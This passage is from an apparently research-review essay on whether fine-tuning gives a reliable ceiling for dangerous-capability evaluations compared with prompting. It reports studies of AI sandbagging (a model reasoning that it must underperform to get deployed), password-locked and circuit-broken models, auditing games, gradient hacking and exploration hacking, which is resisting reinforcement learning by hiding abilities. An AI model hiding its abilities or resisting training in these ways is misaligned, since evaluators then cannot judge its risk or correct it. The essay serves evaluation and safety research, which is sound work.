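An evaluator could want the score from a tampering attack to rise and fall with what prompts can achieve, so that it shows which models are most vulnerable, or to be a ceiling that prompts don't exceed. A score can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Suppose the best prompts score 30%, 40% and 50% on three models. Attack scores of 15%, 20% and 25% would track those results perfectly but be too low every time. Attack scores of 66%, 64% and 65% would be a ceiling for all three models but rank them wrongly.

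Che and colleagues found that the success of activation attacks, weight deletion and fine-tuning on unrelated text tracked the success of input attacks, while fine-tuning on biology gave the ceiling. When they used the results of some attacks to predict the worst that input attacks could do, adding tampering results modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

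The ceiling matters more for a decision about release. It held for 64 of 65 models, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. All 65 descend from one small model, and most are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs. They are therefore far from 65 independent trials, and the researchers warn that the points in their comparison aren't independent.

The study also included a harder test, an input attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew the attack. This is the closest the study comes to the case that worries evaluators, in which a user finds a prompt that nobody on the test team has thought of. Fine-tuning matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models and fell short on the other five, about 8%.

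The ceiling also applies only to the test used to measure it. Models that did well on WMDP-Bio tended to do well on the institute's own biology evaluation, which used different questions (a correlation of 0.64). But after the researchers adjusted for that, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio predicted little about the institute's results. Evidence that a model can't exceed 60% on one biology test is therefore weak evidence about what score prompting might reach on another.

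Che and colleagues repeated the experiment to test refusals instead of missing knowledge, using nine versions of the same Llama model that others had trained. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with anything. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks. Nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack, but tampering results correlated well with a separate attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several messages. These tests concern willingness to answer, which matters less here because testers can use a helpful-only model.

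### The model that nobody had altered

The first row of the table should worry evaluators most, because the best input attack on the original Llama scored 75% and the best tampering attack scored 71%. A tester who reported 71% as the ceiling would have set it 4 points too low.

Two features of the experiment help to explain this. First, unlearning was itself a form of training in nearly every case, so more training could easily reverse the damage it left. The original model had no such damage, so fine-tuning lost that advantage. Second, the automated prompt searches used 64 questions of the same kind as the final test to improve their prompts, while the fine-tuning attacks trained only on papers. An evaluator who wanted a proper ceiling would train on questions in the format of the test, as OpenAI did with its tasks for gpt-oss, and doing so here might well have raised the score above 75%.

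So the 4-point failure doesn't prove that prompting beats careful task-specific training. It comes from one model, and each figure is the best of several attacks, which makes small differences unreliable. But a frontier model that has not gone through unlearning resembles the model in the first row more than the others. The 64 successes mostly show that fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge very well. They are much weaker evidence about a model whose default score is already near its best, and testing good prompts as well matters most for such a model.

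### The same chess games in two formats

Chapman (2024), in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, to play chess and found a failure that better data alone might not have fixed. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same problem could affect any test that uses a fixed format.

Chapman took about 6,800 chess games, most of them between people on the website Lichess, stopped each at a random point and asked the model for the next move. The main measure was how often the model proposed an illegal move. Some prompts varied only the wording of the instructions, for example by stating a playing strength, adding sample answers or repeating the task at the end. Others varied the format, giving the model the game so far either as a single block of standard notation or one move at a time, as separate messages in a conversation.

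Before fine-tuning, repeating the task helped a lot, while adding sample answers made play much worse. Among the prompts that reliably produced a reply in the form of a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% to a little over 25%. A sibling model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. OpenAI had built that model to continue text rather than to chat, and Chapman gave it the game as an unfinished tournament record.

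These rates compound over a game. If errors are independent, a player who makes an illegal move 5% of the time plays 40 legal moves in a row in only 13% of games. A player with a 0.25% error rate does so in 90%.

Chapman then fine-tuned the chat model separately for each prompt using best-of-$N$, which trains the model to imitate the best of several moves it proposes. For prompts that differed only in wording, the illegal-move rates converged and the tuned models usually chose the same moves, as the ceiling argument predicts. But models that received the moves one at a time still made clearly more illegal moves than those that received the game in one block, and their choices matched less often. No tuned chat model in either format played legal moves as consistently as the untuned sibling.

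The result looks milder on Chapman's second measure, which was how much worse each move was than the one chosen by Stockfish 16, a strong chess program. The gap between formats was smaller, and even before tuning, the chat model with its best prompts was statistically indistinguishable from the sibling. However, this measure covered only positions where every version in the comparison had made a legal move, so it left out many of the positions that gave the models trouble.

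### What the chess result refutes

Chapman set out the reasoning behind many capability tests to dispute one step of it. A tester picks a sensible prompt, writes good training examples in that format, fine-tunes the model, and measures its score. The tester then assumes that other sensible formats would have produced about the same score, and concludes that nobody else could get much more from the model for much less money. The chess study contradicts the assumption about formats.

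Fine-tuning didn't teach the model to get from one of Chapman's formats to the other, though a reader only has to skip a couple of lines after each move. This counts against the reasoning behind the assumption, which is that a model that has read millions of games presumably has some internal machinery for choosing moves, and fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to it. If so, that should be easy from any readable format, and every competent run should end at a similar score.

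In symbols, let $F_f$ be the score after fine-tuning in format $f$. A tester who uses the single format $f_0$ measures $F_{f_0}$, while customers who can fine-tune the model in any format they like can reach

$$\max_f F_f \;\ge\; F_{f_0}.$$

For chess, the better format is easy to find because people have long written games that way. For a new kind of agent task, there may be no standard format, and Chapman thinks simple, untried formats might give much better results.

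The study mainly compares tuned models, so it matters most when customers can fine-tune too. It does not show that a user with a clever prompt would beat a well-tuned model. The untuned sibling has different weights from the chat model, so a user could not have matched its near-perfect record by prompting the chat model. Still, the record shows that a closely related model could do the task far better, and a developer who saw that would have good reason to distrust the tuned score and keep looking.

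Chapman states a much broader conclusion, that fine-tuned performance provides very little information about the best performance a large number of people could achieve by fine-tuning with different prompts. Fabien Roger, a co-author of *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, replied that the title oversold the results. He suggested that the model may not have been fine-tuned enough. He also thought the result might be specific to GPT-3.5's chess, because the model had probably seen an enormous number of games in standard notation. An unfamiliar format might therefore make it play worse, much as GPT-4 gets worse when it has to write in an encoded alphabet.

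Roger asked how many examples Chapman had used, whether Chapman had tried different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, and whether each result came from more than one run. In Roger's own experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning had been badly underpowered when these settings were wrong. He wondered whether training on known good moves instead of the model's own best attempts would have closed the gap. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very light form of low-rank adaptation that was too weak for this task.

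These are good reasons to doubt the general claim that fine-tuning can't overcome a bad format. They are less reassuring to an evaluator because, if Roger is right, an apparently reasonable run on a commercial service gave a misleadingly low score due to settings a more careful tester would have changed. An evaluator could not have detected this from the score alone.

Another commenter agreed with Roger about the title and wrote that people should be very careful about claiming that any particular fine-tuning run gives an upper bound, because small changes in the setup can greatly affect the result, particularly with reinforcement learning. But it remains plausible that trying very hard at fine-tuning brings out capabilities more efficiently than trying very hard at prompting, and the commenter thought this was closer to what people mean when they call fine-tuning an upper bound.

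That is the version of the claim worth defending, and neither experiment refutes it. It also requires much more work from the tester, because a single run in one format doesn't count as trying very hard. A team that wants to rely on the ceiling has to vary the format and the training settings as seriously as a prompt writer would vary the words.

### Reasoning models and agents

More recent comparisons point both ways. The tuned models beat the prompted ones in Ye and colleagues' puzzle games, while fine-tuning lowered the score on Yu, Bi and colleagues' office tasks once the scaffold suited the model. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of agents that run on language models, cites a case in favour of training. Fine-tuning a navigation agent called VELMA on navigation examples improved its task completion by 25% relative to prompting. (A relative gain of 25% could mean a rise from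 20% to 25%, or from 60% to 75%.)

Such comparisons are only as good as their prompts, and a prompt that works well for one model can work poorly for another. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that once a model is capable enough, adding more structure to its prompts stops helping and can interfere with how it already reasons. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for testing models inside particular applications, found that rewriting one description had effects of opposite sign across three deployments. It concludes that a prompt is optimised only relative to a particular deployment.

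Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can still gain from better prompts. *PromptFlow* (2025) describes software that improves prompts automatically. On text classification and picking out names, the software raised the scores of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, more than those of Qwen-Max, a non-reasoning model. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to assume that prompt search is pointless for newer models.

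Comparing this year's fine-tuned score with a prompt written for last year's model is therefore a weak test, and may make the ceiling look more reliable than it is. The tester should also search for a new prompt after fine-tuning, because training changes the weights and the best prompt for the original model may no longer be the best. Like reinforcement learning, a prompt search can exploit a faulty grader, a risk that *Beyond Leaderboards* mentions, so a high score from a strange prompt doesn't by itself prove that the ceiling has failed.

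Evidence about where a model's abilities come from also helps in judging the ceiling. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples that raised a model's reasoning to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The work takes this as a sign that the model already had the ability, and argues that what a model learned in pre-training limits both fine-tuning and prompting.

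The argument's claim that no amount of later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pre-training is too strong. Fine-tuning taught Petrov and colleagues' small transformer a counting task that no prefix could elicit. *NeuReasoner* (2026) notes that the evidence for latent reasoning comes mainly from mathematics and coding. It describes an attempt to recover other kinds of thinking from a single model through structured prompting, without external tools, but risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty remained hard to recover. Depending on the cognitive measure, model size either widened the method's benefit or erased it.

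A fine-tuned score may therefore be close to the best prompted score on a mathematics test and far above it on a test of judgement under risk. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't assume that the gap on one kind of task will hold for another. Gains on different tasks also have no natural common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed converting the gain from a prompt, a tool or a scaffold into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. This makes the gains comparable, but an evaluator still can't tell from it whether the prompt writers tried as hard as the people doing the training.

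Effort and skill can make a large difference even between two attempts by the same group. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers revised the stages that follow most of pre-training and raised its average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48. The first version came from a capable team that wanted it to do well, yet its score of 35 was 13 points too low as an estimate of the most the underlying model could score.

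## Whether training recovers abilities a model hides

In the experiments so far, models scored below their best because of a poor prompt, an awkward format or earlier training that had suppressed their knowledge. A model might also sandbag (score badly on purpose), which worries evaluators because a dangerous model could appear safe.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI models, summarises two experiments. In one, the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the model did so. In the other, the model had the goal of advancing mathematics and was told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

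As Hubinger argued, prompted tests do little to stop a model from hiding its abilities, because nothing penalises a wrong answer. Hiring more prompt writers doesn't help much if the model recognises all their prompts as tests.

The danger is a model that hides its abilities from testers but performs fully for someone else, since a model that hid them from everyone would be of little use to an attacker.

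### Why training should remove the habit

According to Clymer's analysis for Redwood Research, a sandbagging model follows a line of reasoning such as "I must do badly to appear safe". If gradient descent can lower the loss just by removing that reasoning, it probably will. Clymer expects this to take few examples because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples.

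This argument needs two conditions:

- If the model would hold back on the test, it must also hold back on the training tasks. Otherwise training has nothing to correct.
- Where the model holds back in training, this must raise the loss or lower the reward by enough that training removes the habit.

The simplest way to meet the first condition is to split one set of questions at random, train on one part and test on the other. But a random split can fail when the training set is small. Suppose a model withholds answers to 3% of a set of biology questions, and the questions in that 3% are all about one technique. The probability that 16 random training questions include none of them is $0.97^{16}$, or 61%. With 128 training questions, it falls to 2%.

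Even with a random split, demonstrations also differ from the test, because the model trains on text that somebody else wrote but continues its own text in the test. Fabien Roger, whose argument Clymer cites, points out that a model able to notice this difference could imitate well in training and still do badly in the test. Clymer suggests watching for a growing gap between how well a model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

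The second condition can fail when a model rarely holds back. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% instead of 90% on 5 of 1,000 training tasks. Its loss on each of those tasks is 2.3 instead of 0.1, but its average loss rises by only 0.011. Training might not correct such a small error, which matters if succeeding at just one of the tasks would be dangerous.

### What unlocks a password-locked model

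Nobody knows the best prompted score of an ordinary model, so the researchers behind *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* hid an ability whose size they knew. They fine-tuned a model on the data

$$D = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(w + x + w,\; y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer and $w$ is the password, which appears before and after the problem. The model learns to answer like the stronger model $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ when the password is present and like the weak model $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned this locked model without using the password and compared its new score with the score the locked model gets when given the password.

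They did this for programming problems, mathematics, critiques of faulty code and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For example, the programming model, which had 7 billion parameters, imitated a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because its single-letter answers give training much less information than a page of working. Prompting did far worse. It raised the score only when the prompt contained something very close to the password, and worked examples didn't help.

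Training on poor demonstrations often recovers only part of a model's hidden ability. When the researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, and adding more demonstrations of that quality didn't close the gap. The paper notes that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

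Code critiques also stayed well below the unlocked score, even with good demonstrations. The strong critiques came from a model trained with a form of reinforcement learning, and the locked model probably couldn't match them by imitating reference critiques. This is again a limit of imitation and doesn't involve deception.

Training a model on one kind of problem often recovered its hidden ability on others. Demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, worked as well as demonstrations from all branches or levels. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one also raised the score on the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject.

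However, demonstrations from a subject that had not been part of the locking were not very effective. A tester therefore can't count on training with harmless material to reveal an ability that a model hides only on dangerous tasks.

### When rewards were not enough

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without showing the model any. In their best-known method, expert iteration, the model wrote 640 answers in each round, a program picked the best 64, and the model trained on those. After 50 rounds, the model had recovered most of its hidden ability in programming and critiques, provided the weak model it imitated was good enough.

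Reinforcement learning did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which was very weak at mathematics. The locked model rarely produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward. In an extreme version, the locked model imitated a program that picked words at random, and reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Starting with some mediocre demonstrations often helped the model reach a high score in fewer steps.

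Fine-tuning usually makes shallow changes that more training can easily undo, so locks added by fine-tuning might be unrealistically weak. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

### Abilities hidden by rerouting

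*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), tested the ordinary password lock and a stronger way of hiding an ability, called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking retrains the model so that its internal activations move far from their usual values whenever the password is missing. On coding problems, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered an ability hidden this way. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) note in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs, largely failed on circuit-broken models.

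These results favour training, but a later test on the same two kinds of model is less encouraging. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations. The scores are for multiple-choice questions, and those for methods that involve training are averaged over five runs.

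| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

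On the password-locked base model, full fine-tuning scored 28%, 30 points below a prompt with five worked examples. A tester who reported 28% as the ceiling would have been badly wrong, since any user could have beaten it by pasting in a few solved questions. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning scored twice as high as the same kind of prompt. The better method depended on how the ability was hidden, which a tester wouldn't know.

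The poor fine-tuning results are less surprising because the earlier locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. Results also varied greatly between runs. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed a model, Qwen3-32B, to answer wrongly. Full fine-tuning then brought it to an average of 64% on MMLU, with a 19-point spread between runs, while five worked examples brought it to 73%. A short prompt search and several repeated runs would have exposed both the weak fine-tuning result and the variation between runs.

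The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method. They looked for attention heads (the units that collect information from elsewhere in the text) whose activity was less closely tied to that of related heads when the model was sandbagging, and trained only those heads. This gave steadier results, which suggests that a few demonstrations can be enough if the training changes the right part of the model. But the method requires examples of the model both behaving honestly and sandbagging, and a tester may not know how to get both from a model that hides its ability for its own reasons.

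### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew that their models were hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested evaluators who didn't know. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tests unless it saw a password. Oak did badly only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

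In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. For each test, it trained repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus, a stronger model, solving one task. This always raised Cedar's score above the score that the password unlocked. The team now confidently identified Cedar, but it ran out of time to train on capture-the-flag tasks and still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those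 tasks by about 35 points.

Training also raised honest models' scores. One of them gained 10 points on the science test GPQA Diamond, and the small Llama model that the blue team used as an honest reference gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. So the blue team couldn't treat every large gain as a sign of sandbagging.

Those gains are false alarms for someone trying to find out which model is lying, but most of them are useful for setting a ceiling, because a score that rises after one demonstration was too low to begin with, whatever the reason. But not all of the gain was hidden ability. Oak gained about 35 points from training and only 13 from its password. Most models also became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The scores may also be slightly too high because the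 team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test.

Taylor and colleagues also trained models on one test and measured the effect on another. Training Cedar, which held back on nearly everything, on a single science question raised its score on capture-the-flag exercises by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning question raised its score on reasoning tasks by 7 points and did not improve its score on capture-the-flag exercises. The Oak result is what the first of Clymer's conditions predicts, because Oak wasn't holding back on the reasoning tasks, so training on them had no habit of holding back to correct.

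Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals to almost zero, but neither sandbagger's scores improved, and most got worse. *The Elicitation Game* had reported more success with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier work often used training data much closer to the final test, which could explain the difference. Either way, removing refusals isn't enough when a model might be hiding a particular skill.

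The game involved only one blue team, and all the tests had clear right answers. For open-ended research tasks, nobody may be able to write an ideal demonstration. Demonstrations from another model can also worsen a reasoning model's performance. For such cases, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, as long as someone can judge the results.

### Whether a model could resist demonstrations

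Hubinger's trust in fine-tuned tests depends on the assumption that gradient hacking is very hard. Gradient hacking, broadly defined, is when a model chooses its outputs so that training changes it in the way it prefers or leaves it unchanged.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* defends that assumption for current models with an argument from research on tamper resistance, the attempt to build models that attackers can't easily retrain. The argument runs as follows:

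1. Researchers working on tamper resistance can choose the training data, the training method and every weight in the model.
2. A model that wanted to resist training could affect only its own activations and outputs, so it has fewer options than the researchers.
3. One of the leading methods, which optimises the weights directly for resistance to fine-tuning, still gives way after several hundred steps of further training.
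4. If people with more control can't make a model that resists, a model of roughly human ability would probably find it hard to make itself resist.

This argument is sensible, but no experiment has tested it directly. Its third step depends on how good today's methods are, and according to the essay itself, tamper resistance will probably improve. The argument also applies only when the tester has questions with known answers and draws the training and test questions from the same set.

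The figure of several hundred steps also matters to testers, because Che and colleagues' much shorter runs recovered little from their tamper-resistant model, and a longer run might have recovered more. But the model's resistance came with severe damage that testers would easily notice.

Clymer adds that gradient hacking would require a model to understand its own workings in detail and plan very reliably. Testers could make it harder still by adding noise to the model or training only parts of it. The results from Niyigaba and colleagues support his view that ordinary failures are the greater worry.

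### Whether a model could resist rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model shows, so a model could resist it through exploration hacking, which means strategically avoiding its most promising approaches. The effect would be the same as when the locked mathematics models imitated a very weak model, except that here the model would be holding back deliberately.

The best evidence that a model can keep an ability hidden through training comes from Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*. They fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, then tried to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning on tasks involving biosecurity and AI research. The models successfully resisted and kept their performance on related tasks.

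The researchers had trained those models to resist, so the result doesn't show that a model would start resisting on its own. But Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training, and do so more often when they get that information indirectly from their environment. This doesn't show that the models could carry out the strategy successfully, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss.

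Clymer suggests that testers respond by steering the model. People would propose a promising approach, tell the model to follow it, and check whether it does so competently. One trained model could supply the proposals and another could check the work. If a result looked suspiciously poor, a person would write a better attempt for the model to learn from. This is a good plan for tasks where people know roughly what a good attempt looks like, but it is much less useful where they don't.

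### Tasks that people can check but not do

How much of this matters depends partly on whether a hopeful hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do any task it is capable of, as long as people can check whether it has done it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester who couldn't break into the target computer could still tell at once whether the model had succeeded, by checking whether it had found the secret string. The hypothesis doesn't cover models vastly more capable than people.

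The obvious argument that training can recover hidden abilities is that the model already has the skill, so training only has to bring it out. Each checked attempt pushes the model toward showing that skill. If the hypothesis is true, evaluators could trust their results on many dangerous tasks, even when the model would otherwise hide what it can do.

The experiments much better support a weaker version of the claim, which covers only tasks that people can do themselves. A tester can write demonstrations of these tasks, and good demonstrations have recovered hidden abilities from most of the models described here. The stronger version also covers tasks that nobody on the team knows how to do. For those, the tester has to wait for the model to succeed before rewarding it, and Jang and colleagues' models show that a success may never come.

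A cautious model might still choose not to hold back on such tasks. It can't easily tell what its testers know how to do, especially if they have help from other AI systems. If it holds back on a task they can demonstrate, they may retrain it and change its goals in the process. Such caution is plausible, but testers would then be relying on the model's uncertainty about what they can do, and they would have to guess how it weighed the risk.

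The hypothesis also holds only "with rare exceptions," and a tester who can't say in advance which tasks are exceptions can't rule out that the task at hand is one. The hypothesis is worth testing, but for now it is too uncertain to support a ceiling on a task that nobody can demonstrate.

### Models built to hide and models that learn to

The main objection to all of these experiments is that the researchers made the models underperform. A model that started sandbagging on its own might do it differently, and training might not remove the behavior as easily.

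The password-lock paper lists several differences between locked models and real sandbaggers. A locked model's behaviour depends simply on whether a password is present, while a real sandbagger's could depend on its situation in much more complicated ways. The locked models had also been specially trained in the skill they hid, which may have made it easier to recover. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* considers it unlikely that the password-locked models really understood that they were sandbagging, but still regards them as a possible analogy.

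Taylor and colleagues accept that a real sandbagger might adapt to attempts to draw out its abilities, which would make it harder to test than Cedar. But it might also have to work out when and how to hold back, and a tester could catch that reasoning if the model wrote it down. Cedar didn't have to work this out because it had been trained to hold back.

Clymer replies that a few diverse examples can provide substantial evidence when a sound theory supports them. The theory predicts that training will remove underperformance whenever it raises the loss, whatever mechanism produces it. If training recovers abilities from models that hide them in very different ways, the exact mechanism matters less, and researchers don't need a perfect copy of a natural sandbagger.

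The examples of models that hide abilities are now fairly diverse. Tan and colleagues built 48 models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. Their edits to the models' activations show that these methods hide abilities through different internal mechanisms. Changing a single value at one layer restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 models of the first three kinds, but it failed at every layer of the circuit-broken ones. Training on demonstrations has recovered hidden abilities in both password-locked and circuit-broken models, although not in every run.

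The reply is convincing enough to act on when the model is trained on demonstrations of the dangerous task itself. The theory explains the failures as well as the successes. Oak's hidden skill survived training on other tasks because that training didn't involve the skill, and weak demonstrations left part of the ability hidden because the model could match them without doing its best work. The reply is much less convincing for reinforcement learning, because the theory assumes that the better behaviour occurs during training and is rewarded, and exploration hacking prevents this.

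Clymer also names two problems that more examples can't solve. First, a model capable of gradient hacking might hide that ability from the experiment designed to test for it. Second, researchers can check whether training recovers an ability only if they can bring it out some other way, such as with a password, so they can't build a stress test for an ability that no known method reveals.

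## How far off the ceiling can be, and what margin to add

A fine-tuned model's score can be too low a ceiling on what prompting can achieve if the training run went badly, or too high if training taught the model a skill that no prompt could have drawn out.

Let $M$ be the best score that prompting could get, $T$ the points that training on the tester's data could add by teaching something new, and $U$ the points that the tester's own run failed to bring out. Then

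$$F = M + T - U.$$

Suppose $M$ is 50%, $T$ is 12 points and $U$ is 5 points. The tester reports 57%, which is 7 points above what anyone could get by prompting and 5 points below what a more skilled customer could get by fine-tuning on the same data. The tester sees only the 57%, not the two gaps. If $T$ and $U$ happened to be equal, the ceiling would equal the best prompt's score.

### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

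One way to judge how much fine-tuning teaches a model is to train only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that did this with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in 800,000. A set that small can't store much new knowledge, so the model probably had most of the ability already.

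Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more direct measure, which counts the useful information that a model takes from its training data. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning but measured in bits, so it is 2 bits when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 25%. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse the model did on each training example, just before training on it, than the finished model does on new examples:

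$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before example $i$, $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits after 1,000 training examples. Model A reaches 0.2 bits after only five examples, so its EDL is $5 \times 1.8 = 9$ bits. Model B improves steadily over all 1,000, so its loss averages 0.9 bits above its final level, and its EDL is 900 bits. A tester who saw only the scores before and after training couldn't tell the two apart, but Model B had to learn a hundred times as much.

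*Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to real models, reports that bringing out an existing ability sometimes takes only a single example, and takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new ability to a comparable level. This matters for security because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with little data and computing power may be able to unlock an ability the model already has. Teaching the model a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

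EDL has limits as a safety measure. It is based on loss, while capability thresholds usually depend on scores, and the two don't always improve together. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 restored substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. EDL also averages over all the data, so a skill that matters on only a few inputs, which could be a dangerous one, contributes little to the total.

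A low EDL also doesn't prove that a prompt could bring out the ability. Training on one demonstration can unlock a password-locked model, but a prompt writer who doesn't know the password may never unlock it. Still, if a little training restores an ability, a cautious tester should assume that someone could find a prompt for it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A model trained on demonstrations can learn something new from the demonstrator. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model learns only from its own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning adds ability or just makes solutions the model could already produce more likely.

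Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the original model many more attempts. As an invented example, suppose a model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, so its expected pass@256 is about 96%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers the rate on B to zero, the average for a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

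Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes the original model's solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did increase the number of problems it could solve.

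Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original version at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. A smaller model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand.

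Lucky answers probably explain part of the disagreement but can't easily explain all of it. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to 25 very hard problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that found conditions under which each side is right. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised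 pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training problems that were much too hard or too easy didn't produce the same gains.

This fits *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), which separates a model's ability to carry out each part of a task from its ability to produce a whole solution. A model might know what every step of a laboratory protocol does but never compare two steps to find a contradiction. In Qu's experiments with three small models, knowing all the parts wasn't always enough, because reinforcement learning had nothing to reward if the model never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on how to combine the parts then made large gains possible.

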